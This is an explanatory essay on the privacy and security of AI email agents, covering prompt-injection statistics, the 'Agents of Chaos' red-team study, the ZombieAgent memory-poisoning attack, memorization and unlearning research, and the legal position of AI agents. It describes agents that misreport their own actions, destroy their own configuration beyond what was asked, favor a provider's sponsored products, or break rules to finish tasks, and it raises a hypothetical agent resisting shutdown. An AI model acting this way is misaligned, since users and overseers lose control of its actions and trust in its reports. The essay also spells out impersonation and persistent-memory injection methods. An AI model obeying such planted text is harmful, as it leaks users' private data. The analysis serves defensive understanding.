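A low failure rate adds up over repeated attacks, as it does over thousands of ordinary turns. Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the others turn out. The chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Astra's 99.79% on OpenAI's test corresponds to p = 0.0021, which makes the chance of at least one success about 19% over 100 attacks and about 50% over 330.

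Real attacks are unlikely to be independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. In Sol's July benchmark results, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, about 38% of attackers would succeed within 15 attempts, but only 20.0% did. A model that has resisted several attacks in a particular situation will probably resist the next one there too, so the formula can overstate the risk.

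It can also understate the risk, because an attacker who sees why one message failed can write a better one, in which case p rises with each attempt. Shade is an extreme case of this.

Ordinary mail also contains few attacks nearly this good, and many real attackers will send something crude that a current model easily resists. If one attack as good as those in OpenAI's test reached a mailbox every month, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 2.5% at Astra's failure rate. The risk is much lower for someone who attracts no skilled attackers, and it might be higher for a journalist or company executive.

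But an attacker can target many people at once. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarizes it. At an average failure rate of 0.21%, a thousand such emails would succeed about twice on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. However, if many of the recipients use the same model with a similar setup, most attack emails would fail almost everywhere, and a rare one might work on hundreds of people.

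### What happened when twenty researchers attacked working agents

Benchmarks use prepared scenarios, but a working agent faces a wider range of approaches. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to a group of OpenClaw agents and trying to break them. Each agent ran on an isolated server with an email account, file storage, persistent memory and access to a shared chat service. It could run any command and change any of its own configuration files.

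The paper describes eleven failures, one of which came from a test after the two weeks had ended. Several involved private mail. In one, a researcher who was not the agent's owner complained about a lost message, claimed to be in a hurry and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent gave the researcher 124 records showing senders and subjects. When asked for more, it sent the text of nine emails unrelated to the researcher.

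Another agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number contained in an email. But when the stranger asked for the full email, the agent shared it unredacted, including the Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. It had apparently recognized that the number was sensitive when the stranger asked for it directly, but not when it was part of a longer document.

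In a third case, a researcher changed their display name on the chat service to match that of an agent's owner. The agent spotted the deception in the channel they had been using, because the account's ID number hadn't changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation, accepted the false name, and deleted its own memory and configuration files on request. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded this way, which shows why a run of failed attacks is only weak evidence of safety.

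Other failures required no theft. One agent wiped its own email setup to protect a secret that a stranger had shared. This left its owner without a working mail agent, and the original message was still on the mail provider's server. A researcher disabled another owner's mail server by sending about ten emails with large attachments. One outsider persuaded an agent to save in its memory a link to a set of rules that the outsider could keep editing.

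The agents did resist many attacks, and the paper describes five cases. One agent rejected instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, along with more than a dozen variations on fake administrator commands. Agents also refused to forge an email's sender and to alter stored messages directly. Another agent refused a suspicious request about its files and warned a second agent, which had already complied.

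Two agents also rejected an email in which someone posing as their owner claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right to reject it, but their check was unreliable because they messaged the owner's chat account, which the sender had described as stolen. A thief in control of that account would have given them the same reassurance.

The agents did best against attempts that looked like attacks and worst against requests that sounded routine or came from someone who seemed upset. The email that emptied the Google Drive worked similarly. Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to agents having no reliable way to tell whom they serve. An agent's instructions may name an owner, but it often can't verify that a message came from that person. They found that agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most recently, urgently or forcefully.

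The study was designed to find out whether such failures could happen, and it did not estimate how common they are. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6, both older than the models in the table above. A newer model would probably refuse some of these requests, and a more restrictive setup would have prevented some of the damage whatever the model did.

Current models distinguish instructions from data in the great majority of tests, even when skilled attackers try to confuse them, but nothing in their design guarantees that they will do so every time. Shapira and colleagues go too far when they argue that instructions and data are "fundamentally indistinguishable" as tokens, and that this makes prompt injection a structural feature of these agents rather than a fixable bug.

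### Will training make the risk negligible?

There is a reasonable case that it will. On OpenAI's own test, failures fell by a factor of about 18 from one measurement to the next, and outside benchmarks also show large improvements. OpenAI expects further improvement because each stronger attacker provides material for training a more resistant model. After Opus 5 came out in July, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Real attackers also have disadvantages that test attackers do not. Anthropic points out that they usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed.

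Employees make mistakes with email too, and employers still let them open attachments. If an agent falls for fewer malicious messages than its user would, it may be odd to reject the agent because it sometimes fails.

If an agent sent a wrong reply at random once in 500 messages, most of the mistakes would be trivial. But an attacker looks for the one message in 500 that works and uses it to do harm. People also differ in what fools them, but many agents run on the same model, so a message that fools one agent may fool many others.

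Attackers can also practice. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office, and a close simulation of that agent. GPT-Red refined its attacks on the simulation, then used them on the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth more than $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and canceling another customer's order. A criminal would usually know less about the target, but could still practice on the same commercial model or an open-source agent such as OpenClaw.

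The stronger version of Shade is a reason not to declare the problem solved. Its 91% success rate against Opus 5 appeared about two months after Cherny's remark, and the model hadn't changed. Gray Swan had built a better attacker, and someone with worse intentions could do that too.

Training has probably made the risk small for a person with an ordinary mailbox, a recent model and little to attract a skilled attacker. A company that runs agents for a million people can't be as confident. It has to expect that someone will search for a message that works, and at a failure rate of 0.21%, a single wave of expert attacks on all of them would succeed about 2,100 times. The harm from one success can range from a misfiled newsletter to a bank account lost through a stolen password-reset message. For these reasons, David C urges developers to concentrate on limits outside the model.

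## What does an agent keep of what it has read?

After an agent reads a user's email, copies of what it read may remain outside the mailbox. People often use the phrase "learned from the messages" to cover several different processes. A message can leave a trace in four places.

| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts | Who can delete it | Effect on later behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text of the current session, including opened messages | Until the session ends or the harness summarizes it | The user, by ending the session | Influences every later step of that session |
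| Persistent memory | Notes that the agent saves for later sessions | Until someone removes them | The user, and often the agent | The harness loads the notes into later sessions |
| Provider's logs | Saved conversations, often with the results of tool calls | Typically up to 30 days after deletion, sometimes years | The provider, usually at the user's request | None, unless the user reopens the chat or the provider trains on it |
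| Weights | Small changes to numbers, with no separate copy of the text | As long as anyone uses the model | The provider, reliably only by retraining | Can affect answers to any user |

Reading a mailbox does not by itself change the model's weights, because producing text uses the weights without altering them. Only training changes them, and the provider runs training separately, on text it has collected.

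If the agent knows the landlord's name the next day, the harness probably supplied it, either from a saved note or from a new search of the mailbox.

### How a note in memory can outlast an attack

Persistent memory is ordinary text. The agent saves a note such as "the user's landlord prefers short replies", and the harness puts it into the context window of later sessions. In a hosted product, the notes are stored on the provider's servers, while an agent like OpenClaw keeps them in files on the computer that runs it.

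When ChatGPT's Memory setting is on, OpenAI may use eligible information from a connected Gmail or Drive account to personalize later answers. Users can review and delete saved memories, but disconnecting Gmail doesn't delete the memories or the old chats. Deleting a memory doesn't disconnect Gmail, so ChatGPT could read the same message again. A user who wants to undo all of this has to disconnect Gmail, delete the memories and delete the chats separately.

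An injected instruction that reaches only the context window normally stops working when the session ends. If the agent saves it to memory, the harness will keep loading it into later sessions. In *Agents of Chaos*, an outsider exploited this by getting an agent to save a link to editable rules, and the security company Radware demonstrated something similar in ChatGPT.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack in which a user shared one file containing hidden instructions, and ChatGPT saved them to its memory. From then on, even in new chats, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering the user. In the demonstration, that task was to leak private data. Radware also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. Cutting off the agent's outside communication, one way to break the "lethal trifecta", would not prevent such advice, because no data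 has to leave the account.

OpenAI had already restricted the use of memory and connected accounts in the same chat, but Radware found a way around the restriction. It reported the problem on September 26, 2025, OpenAI fixed it on December 16, and Radware (2026) announced the findings on January 8. OpenAI did not detail the fix, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether it covers related attacks.

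OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* now states that some app calls and sensitive sources can block new memories. That block is an enforced boundary if the harness applies it. It would also help if the harness recorded which document each note came from. A user who discovered a malicious file could then find and delete whatever the agent had saved from it.

### What providers keep and what they train on

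Unless the model runs on the user's own computer, every message the agent opens passes through a provider's servers. Providers save conversations so that users can return to them, and sometimes to investigate abuse.

On personal accounts, OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, except those it has already de-identified or must keep for security or legal reasons. Anthropic also removes deleted chats from its back-end systems within 30 days. If the user allows training, however, it may keep de-identified chats in its training systems for up to five years, a period it introduced in 2025 for new and resumed chats. If the user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic may also store the whole conversation for up to five years, but without raw content from connected accounts.

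Training rules are harder to follow because all three large providers treat a connected account differently from the conversation about it.

OpenAI does not train its general models directly on data from connected Google apps, or on anything derived from that data, with three exceptions: conversations users submit as feedback, material they paste or upload, and material that appears in ChatGPT's response. The last exception matters most for a mail assistant. If the agent opens the tax return to answer the landlord, the file stays out of training, but the income figure can be used for training if it appears in the draft reply. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Turning off "Improve the model for everyone" keeps connected data out of training even when it appears in the conversation.

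Google makes a similar distinction for Gemini. According to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, the company does not train generative models directly on a user's Gmail inbox or Drive. But if the Keep Activity setting is on, it uses Gemini activity for training, which includes data from connected apps. A user who reads only the assurance about the inbox could easily be misled.

Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user allows it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, this excludes raw content from connectors such as Google Drive, unless the user copies it into the conversation. Claude's summary of that content is presumably part of the conversation, and so eligible for training. The user's permission also covers data that Anthropic collects through Claude for Chrome, its browser agent. The same email might therefore stay out of training if Claude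 reads it through a connector but be eligible if Claude reads it on a webmail page. Separately, Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its usage policy.

Business accounts have stricter defaults. OpenAI does not train on data from Business, Enterprise or Edu workspaces by default. Anthropic does not train on commercial customers' chats unless they join its development partner program or submit material as feedback. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes inputs and outputs from developers who use its API within 30 days, except when it needs to keep them to comply with the law or enforce its usage policy, or when the developer uses a service where the customer controls retention.

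A company may have an extra copy of its files on the provider's servers. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) explains that ordinary connections fetch passages when needed and keep them as long as the workspace keeps its chats. "Sync" connections instead copy approved content into a searchable index in advance and update the index every hour. If an employee disconnects a personal account, an index that an administrator manages stays in place.

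The people who wrote to the user have no say in whether their messages are used for training. A landlord, for example, can't switch off training in a tenant's ChatGPT account. De-identification protects them only partly, because removing the user's account ID from a conversation doesn't remove the names in an email. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says the company also uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, but outsiders can't check how much those tools miss.

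### What a model retains from its training text

If a message does enter training, the process adjusts the model's weights to make the message's words slightly more probable. Most texts leave little that anyone can recover, but the model can reproduce some of them word for word.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorization from extractability, which people often confuse. A model has memorized a passage if training on it made the model assign it an unusually high probability. The passage is extractable if someone can also get the model to output it in a realistic number of attempts.

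A correct completion doesn't prove memorization, because a good model can guess many common phrases. To separate memorization from guessing, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage. When asked for the next 10 tokens, it reproduced them exactly for 7.54% of the older passages, but guessing accounted for about a quarter of that rate, judging by its matches on the newer passages. When asked for the next 50 tokens, it reproduced them for 0.74% of the older passages and for only one newer passage, which turned out to overlap with the training data.

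Models memorize much more of famous books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* by this standard, but only 12.3% could be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the remaining passages had a probability of around 10⁻²¹ of appearing in any one attempt, so a 95% chance of seeing such a passage at least once would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

Information that is nearly impossible to extract from a model today may become easier to extract after more training. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested models on the email addresses of 200 people from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the bankrupt energy company's email. They left out addresses that a model could guess from the person's name. Given several tries at each address, DeepSeek-V3.1 initially produced 15.5%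 of them. Training it on factual questions that contained no email addresses raised the share to 37.0%. The model still refused requests at least as often as before, so a developer who checked only refusals would have missed the change.

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarizes earlier research, which found that models memorize more when they are larger, when a text is repeated more often and when the prompt includes more context. Enron's emails have been public for years and websites often quote bestsellers, so both are likely to be repeated in training data. A private email that appears there only once is much less likely to be reproduced, though an account number that appears in hundreds of messages carries more risk.

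Commercial products add safeguards against reproducing training text, with mixed results. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, bypassed the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word. They recovered only 4.0% from GPT-4.1, and 10% or less in most of their experiments across books and models. The results show that a product can refuse to reproduce text its model still contains, though the models tested are now old and the results are weak evidence about private mail.

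### Why removing one document is so hard

A document used in training may have slightly changed billions of the model's weights, which other documents changed too. It therefore has no single location in the weights that software could find and erase, as it could with a file.

The reliable way to remove a document from a model is exact unlearning, which means retraining the model without it. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) describes this as infeasible for large language models. Approximate unlearning takes less computation because it adjusts the trained model's weights to reduce the document's influence, for example through further training that makes the document's text less probable. But a model can stop producing a text and still retain information about it, which the paper calls "shallow unlearning".

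Researchers often check whether a model has forgotten deleted records with a score that measures how well a test can tell those records from ones the model never saw. A score of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance, which many people take as evidence that the model has forgotten. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, show that this can be badly misleading. They trained small models further on 1,000 records, then trained fresh copies without 200 of them. In one setup the fresh copies, which had never seen those 200 records, scored 0.257, so a perfect deletion would have failed the test. The comparison records came from a different population, and with better-matched ones the score was 0.523.

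In a setup where the test did work, Gulati and Wunder tried three approximate methods. They required each to remove the trace of the deleted records, leave the other records largely unaffected and preserve the model's general quality. No configuration met all three requirements. The models had only 1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters and the set of added records was known, a much easier case than a large model trained on a vast collection of text. Checking the test also required some exact retraining, which approximate methods are meant to avoid.

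*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) adds the requirement that the provider be able to show the user evidence of the deletion. This is hard to combine with privacy, because a visible sign that a model has forgotten someone's record also reveals that the record was once there. None of the eleven methods tested in the paper met all its requirements, and ten damaged the model's performance on data it was supposed to keep.

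Their own solution improves the scores by having the original model draft each answer and rejecting drafts that reveal material that was supposed to be deleted. This may well stop other people from getting the user's data by asking the model questions. But it is hard to call this deletion, because the provider has to keep running the original model, which still has the data in its weights.

Even successful unlearning may not survive the compression that providers use to run models more cheaply. Compression often rounds each weight to one of a few values. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning changes a typical weight in an 8-billion-parameter model by about 0.000001, while the rounding steps are about 0.00084 wide. Most of the altered weights therefore round to the same value as before, and the forgotten knowledge can return. The paper cites an earlier finding of up to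 83% recovery. *DurableUn* (2026) points out that regulators might approve the full-precision model while the company's customers use the compressed one.

Ordinary users can keep their mail out of training much more easily than they can get it out afterwards. Checking the training setting before connecting the account matters because changing it later does not affect models the provider has already trained. Anthropic lets people request deletion of their personal data, but warns that these rights are limited and that acting on them in its training data is complex.

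### Can forgetting be enforced?

It is easier to ensure that an agent forgets what it has read if its whole session stays in a place that neither the provider nor the other party can look into. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes this to address a problem that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Richard Nelson identified decades ago. An inventor who wants funding has to show an investor the idea, but the investor can then use it without paying. The inventor may therefore reveal nothing, and both lose a worthwhile deal. A non-disclosure agreement helps only if the inventor can detect a breach and afford to sue.

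The proposal uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed to keep even the machine's owner from seeing or changing what runs inside. The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into it. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the two agents negotiate. If they agree, the program releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either declines, the program deletes the session and releases nothing. A human investor would still know the idea after a failed negotiation, but the agent's knowledge of it exists only as text that the program can erase, because no training takes place inside to change the model's weights.

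The paper's main theorem is that, with perfectly loyal agents and sufficiently secure hardware, the inventor reveals everything and the investor pays. Suppose the invention is worth $100 with investment, and the inventor could make $40 from it without the investor. The deal creates an extra $60, which the agents split equally, so the inventor ends up with $70 and the investor gains $30.

Real agents make mistakes, so each side also sets a limit. The investor gives its agent a budget cap, which prevents a very large overpayment, and the inventor's agent rejects any offer below an acceptance threshold. In the paper's example, where the most valuable possible invention is worth 1, random payment errors wipe out the investor's expected gain once they reach a size of 0.4. With a cap, the investor still gains on average until the errors reach 0.6. Enforcing either limit only requires comparing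 two numbers, so ordinary code can do it whatever the agents say to each other. The limits reduce financial mistakes but don't stop a leak through the hardware.

Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that attackers do sometimes break into this kind of hardware. They suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to collude to reconstruct it. Suppose each provider's breach has a probability p of being detected, and each provider pays a penalty C if the group is caught. The group escapes only if nobody detects any of the breaches, which has probability (1 − p)^k. Collusion doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

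k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

With three providers, a 50% chance of detection for each and a $1 million penalty, the limit is $21 million. The inventor would reveal only part of a more valuable invention. The calculation assumes that breaches are detected independently, but a flaw shared by all the providers' chips would undermine that assumption. It also assumes that the thief cares about money, which might not be true of a stalker looking for a home address.

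Users also have to trust the code. The hardware can issue an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program it is running, but it doesn't show that the program deletes everything or has no bugs. Someone has to inspect the program, and someone has to check the attestation before handing over the secret.

Leaving that check to the agent would be unwise. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) gave ten models the role of an inventor's agent and scored how much each revealed, from 0 to 1. The models revealed 0.303 on average when told that they were not in secure hardware, and 0.445 when told that they were. A successful attestation raised the average only to 0.468, and three models revealed less after receiving one. A failed attestation cut it to 0.091. The models therefore responded sensibly to a failed check, but a bare assurance in the prompt affected them more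 than a successful check did. The experiment only simulated the hardware, and newer models may do better. Even so, ordinary software can verify the attestation and withhold the file if verification fails, without relying on the model's judgment.

The same design could help with the landlord's request for proof of income. An agent inside the protected hardware could read the tax return, check whether the user earns at least three times the rent, and release a yes or no. The surrounding program would have to allow only those two answers, because an agent free to write a paragraph might mention the medical deduction. The program could then erase everything the agent had read, though any copy of the return that the user had already opened in an ordinary chat would remain in the provider's logs.

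## Why can an agent not be bound like a contractor, and who can be?

People already give strangers this kind of access. A freelance bookkeeper may have the same mailbox password and folder of tax returns as the agent in the example, and most clients feel safe enough. They rely on the bookkeeper's promise and on the consequences the bookkeeper would face for breaking it.

### What binds a bookkeeper

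Suppose the bookkeeper signs a promise to keep the client's papers confidential and send nothing without approval. In US law, a promise like this generally becomes a binding contract when both sides agree and each gives something in exchange, here the work and the fee. Both also need legal capacity, the ability to take on legal obligations, which a small child doesn't have.

The bookkeeper also owes duties that may not be on the page. Lawyers call someone who acts on another person's behalf an agent, and the other person the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of US case law that courts widely treat as authoritative, requires both to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The relationship is fiduciary, which means the bookkeeper must put the client's interests first. The bookkeeper must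 also keep the client's information confidential, take reasonable care, follow lawful instructions and tell the client what they would want to know.

If the bookkeeper breaks these duties, the client can end the arrangement and sue. A court can award compensation, take away any profit from the breach and order the bookkeeper to disclose nothing more. Other clients may leave when they hear about it.

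An AI agent can't enter into a contract because it has no legal capacity. If the user asks it to promise never to open the tax folder, the model will probably output a promise. Having that promise in the context window may make the model somewhat more likely to comply, as a written rule does, but it has no legal effect. The agent also receives nothing in exchange, since the subscription fee goes to the provider. It owns nothing that a court could award to the user, and an order to stop would have to go to whoever runs the software.

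Under the Restatement, only a person can be a principal or an agent. "Person" covers individuals, governments and organizations that can hold rights and incur obligations. A comment adds that computer programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls this the apparent consensus but notes that "at present" leaves room for a different rule later. The Restatement also cites only one article in support, and some scholars have argued since the 1990s that a program used like a human agent should count as an agent in law.

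### Would the duties fit if the law changed?

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that agency law would fit badly even then, because too many parties control an AI agent, it can't fulfill a legal agent's duties, and the usual ways of holding a legal agent accountable don't work on it. The table applies the four duties they describe to an AI agent with access to a mailbox.

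| Duty | What it asks of a bookkeeper | Where an AI agent falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act only for the client | The provider's training and system prompt also shape what it does, and it can mistake a stranger's request for the user's |
| Disclosure | Tell the client what they would want to know | It can misreport its own actions. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* said it had deleted some names that were still in its context window |
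| Care | Work as competently as a reasonable bookkeeper would | No profession or body of case law sets a standard for AI agents, and one may complete a task on one run and fail on the next |
| Obedience | Follow lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones | It can miss part of a long set of instructions, and a determined user can sometimes talk it into something unlawful |

The evidence on care and obedience is the most likely to become outdated, because much of it comes from older models and newer ones follow instructions far more reliably. Human bookkeepers also make mistakes, and courts could develop a standard of care for agents as they have for other new kinds of work.

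Divided control is harder to fix, because better training doesn't remove it. A provider can change the agent's model or system prompt at any time, whereas a bookkeeper's former teachers have no say in how the bookkeeper treats a client. In *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* (2025), the legal scholar Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they have a persistent and mostly hidden influence over an agent that is supposed to work for the user.

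*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user stays within budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer. Cheong and colleagues cite tests in which most of the 23 models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

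Agency law also protects the people an agent deals with. If a bookkeeper orders a printer for a client without mentioning the client, the seller can hold the bookkeeper to the deal, so the bookkeeper has a good reason to say who is buying. An AI agent placing the same order has no such reason, because the seller can't collect payment from it if it leaves out the user's name.

But software can do better than people here. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Desai and Riedl point out that developers can require a program to pass on information and leave it little room to disobey, whereas a human agent can keep quiet. For example, a harness could add the user's name to every outgoing message, whatever the model wrote. Desai and Riedl therefore favor using agency law as a list of harms to prevent through software, rather than trying to make software respond to penalties.

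### Why penalties have no hold on an agent

Fiduciary duties work largely by deterrence. Suppose a rival offers the bookkeeper $2,000 for a client's tax return. If the bookkeeper has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, and getting caught would cost $50,000 in damages and lost business, the expected loss is $10,000, so even a bookkeeper with no scruples has a reason to refuse.

Kolt argues that it is unclear how this mechanism would influence an AI agent, which doesn't by default value money or freedom. The agent's output depends on the model's weights and the text in its context window, and a fine changes neither unless somebody acts on it. A user could write "you will pay $50,000 if you leak this" in the prompt. That might help, but only as another written rule, which would work equally well without a court to enforce it.

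Training uses something like reward and punishment, but the provider controls it, so a court that wanted to change an agent's behavior would have to pressure the provider.

Developers could try to build agents that care about penalties, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a reason to take the rival's $2,000, which is the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. One that valued its freedom might resist being shut down, whereas Summer Yue could end her agent's deletions by killing its processes.

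Kolt also argues that penalties address the wrong problem, because they are meant for disloyal agents and AI agents often cause harm through incompetence. This is only partly right, since Anthropic found that models also sometimes break a clear rule to finish a task. Incompetence doesn't explain those cases well, but a fine wouldn't have prevented them either.

### Is learning the problem?

Reading a message doesn't change a model's weights. That is one reason we can't explain all this by saying that an agent learns from whatever text it sees and that no promise about that text could therefore hold. Even if reading did change the weights, the agent would be in much the same position as the bookkeeper.

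A bookkeeper who has read a client's tax return may remember the medical deduction for years. No court can order the bookkeeper to forget it, but a duty of confidentiality limits what the bookkeeper may do with it. An agent may be easier to deal with in this respect, since a user can end the session and delete the agent's notes.

People who can be bound by contract can also be misled, so an agent's vulnerability to misleading outside text doesn't explain the difference either. Criminals trick bookkeepers with fake invoices and messages that appear to come from the boss. Bookkeepers can still make contracts, and the legal question is whether they took reasonable care. In 2000, the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin remarked that computers are easier to fool because they can't tell when someone is joking, or meant 100 but typed 1000. Kolt quotes her remark and adds that language models call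 it into question.

A human promise is worth having partly because people learn from experience. A bookkeeper who loses a client over a leaked document will probably be more careful afterwards. An agent that makes the same mistake will do better next time only if someone retrains the model, changes its instructions or saves a note.

The first of three remaining differences is that the user has no remedy against the agent itself. A deceived bookkeeper may still owe the client compensation and may have insurance to pay it, but when an agent is deceived, any compensation has to come from someone else.

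Copying is another obstacle to binding agents like contractors. Thousands of agents can share one model's flaws, whereas bookkeepers differ in what fools them. It is also unclear which copy would have made a promise. The copy that output "I promise" on Monday may have stopped running by Tuesday, when another copy opens the mail. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, notes that courts may need new doctrines to decide when several copies of a model count as the same actor.

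The text an agent reads can also change its disposition to keep its word. People can tempt or persuade a bookkeeper, but Cheong and colleagues argue that outsiders can't interfere directly with a person's reasoning as they can with an agent's, because the agent's model processes their words together with the user's. That overstates the contrast a little, since persuasion also works through words and most attacks on recent models fail. A stronger argument is that the bookkeeper's reasons for keeping the promise lie outside the conversation. After a clever email arrives, the bookkeeper still has a license, savings and other clients to lose, while the agent has only its training and the contents of its context window, which now include the email.

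### Could the law bind agents anyway?

A corporation can be bound even though it doesn't have a mind. It has no feelings and can't go to prison, yet it signs contracts and usually keeps them. Kolt acknowledges that the problem of punishing something without a body also arises for corporations.

Companies can be bound by contracts, so a mind isn't necessary. But a company has money to lose, and it acts through people who can read a contract and change what the company does, and who would lose their bonuses or jobs if it paid a large fine. A mailbox agent has no assets or staff, so the example of companies supports binding the agent's provider much better than binding the agent itself.

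*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) points out that courts have never been able to observe anyone's intent directly. They infer it from conduct, attribute employees' intent to companies, and sometimes treat it as present because a legal purpose requires it. Intent is therefore a tool for assigning responsibility, and courts can apply it to the actions of software without deciding whether software thinks.

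They separate an entity's legal status from the question of who answers for what it does. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a commentary from the law firm Jones Walker, list the five factors that Gervais and Nay would have courts weigh when deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how far the system went beyond what a person directed
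- whether it kept pursuing a goal past obstacles
- whether its designers meant people to trust it or become attached to it
- how hard its behavior is to explain
- where it was used, for example with vulnerable people

No court has adopted these factors as a test. An agent that got around a locked folder and mailed out a tax return would score highly on at least the first two, and responsibility would then fall on a person or company. Gervais and Nay therefore offer a way to manage without a promise from the agent, and don't claim that it can make one.

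The law currently imposes duties on persons, so O'Keefe compares telling an AI system to follow the law to telling a cow to follow it. O'Keefe proposes making AI agents "legal actors", with duties of their own but not necessarily rights. Developers would then build "law-following" agents that refuse to break the law for their users.

A court could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) takes the similarly practical view that agents acting in the world will in effect either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status. O'Keefe expects the human comparison to work less well as agents do things no person could, such as dealing with hundreds of people at once or erasing their own memory. The comparison also doesn't help with rules written only for AI.

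Not everyone accepts that duties can come without personhood. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee (2026) considers whether an AI system could manage a company and treats the capacity to be a legal person as a precondition. The larger difficulty is getting a duty on paper to change the agent's behavior. O'Keefe proposes training models to comply, but this makes compliance only as reliable as the rest of a model's training. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) raises this objection, noting that developers can't reduce a trained model's behavior to fixed rules as they can with ordinary code. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that a system might learn to satisfy the wording of a law while defeating its purpose.

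Following the law would cover only part of what a user wants from a mailbox agent. It should help when a stranger asks the agent to commit fraud. But no statute forbids telling a landlord about a medical deduction, and "send nothing" is one person's preference. Breaking that instruction would be unlawful only if lawmakers gave agents a general duty of obedience, and the agent would still have to recognize what the instruction required.

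Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib go further and propose contract rights for AI systems. According to Desai and Riedl, Goldstein and Salib's *AI Rights for Economic Flourishing* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence, roughly software as capable as a person, will arrive soon and that the law should then treat it as it treats humans. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) describes the related ideas that AI systems could hold assets, so that courts could fine them as they fine companies, and that users could make agreements directly with the systems instead of with the manufacturer.

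These proposals address the right problem, since an agent with assets would at least have something to lose. Whether it would try to keep them depends on its training, so Kolt's worry about conflicts of interest still applies. Desai and Riedl also fear that legal personhood would shield providers from liability. A provider might give each agent $100 and tell the victims of a leak to sue the agent instead.

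Some experts fear instead that rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts already balance rights against one another and could do so here, and it finds no substantive legal obstacle to an off-switch. If so, rights for AI may be less dangerous than critics think, but they still wouldn't help today's user, whose agent has no bank account and no standing in court.

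### Who answers for what the agent does?

The law can bind the people and companies around the agent, starting with the user. In the US, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that initiates actions or responds to messages without an individual's review. Despite the name, the program is legally a tool. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), an analysis by a US law firm, explains that such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed their actions. The Act's official commentary puts responsibility on the person who uses the machine.

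For example, suppose the landlord emails to propose raising the rent by $100 a month, and the agent replies "Agreed" despite the instruction to send nothing. The landlord sees an acceptance from the tenant's address and can't know about the instruction, so the tenant may well have to pay the increase. A boundary the user sets for the agent doesn't automatically protect the user from third parties.

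The tenant would have some arguments. The Act has a section on errors, and the outcome can depend on whether the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching them, such as having a person confirm each deal. The commentary also says that the intention behind an automated contract comes from "the programming and use of the machine". Proskauer notes that this assumes the programmer and the user want much the same thing, which they may not if the agent was built to favor the developer's commercial partners.

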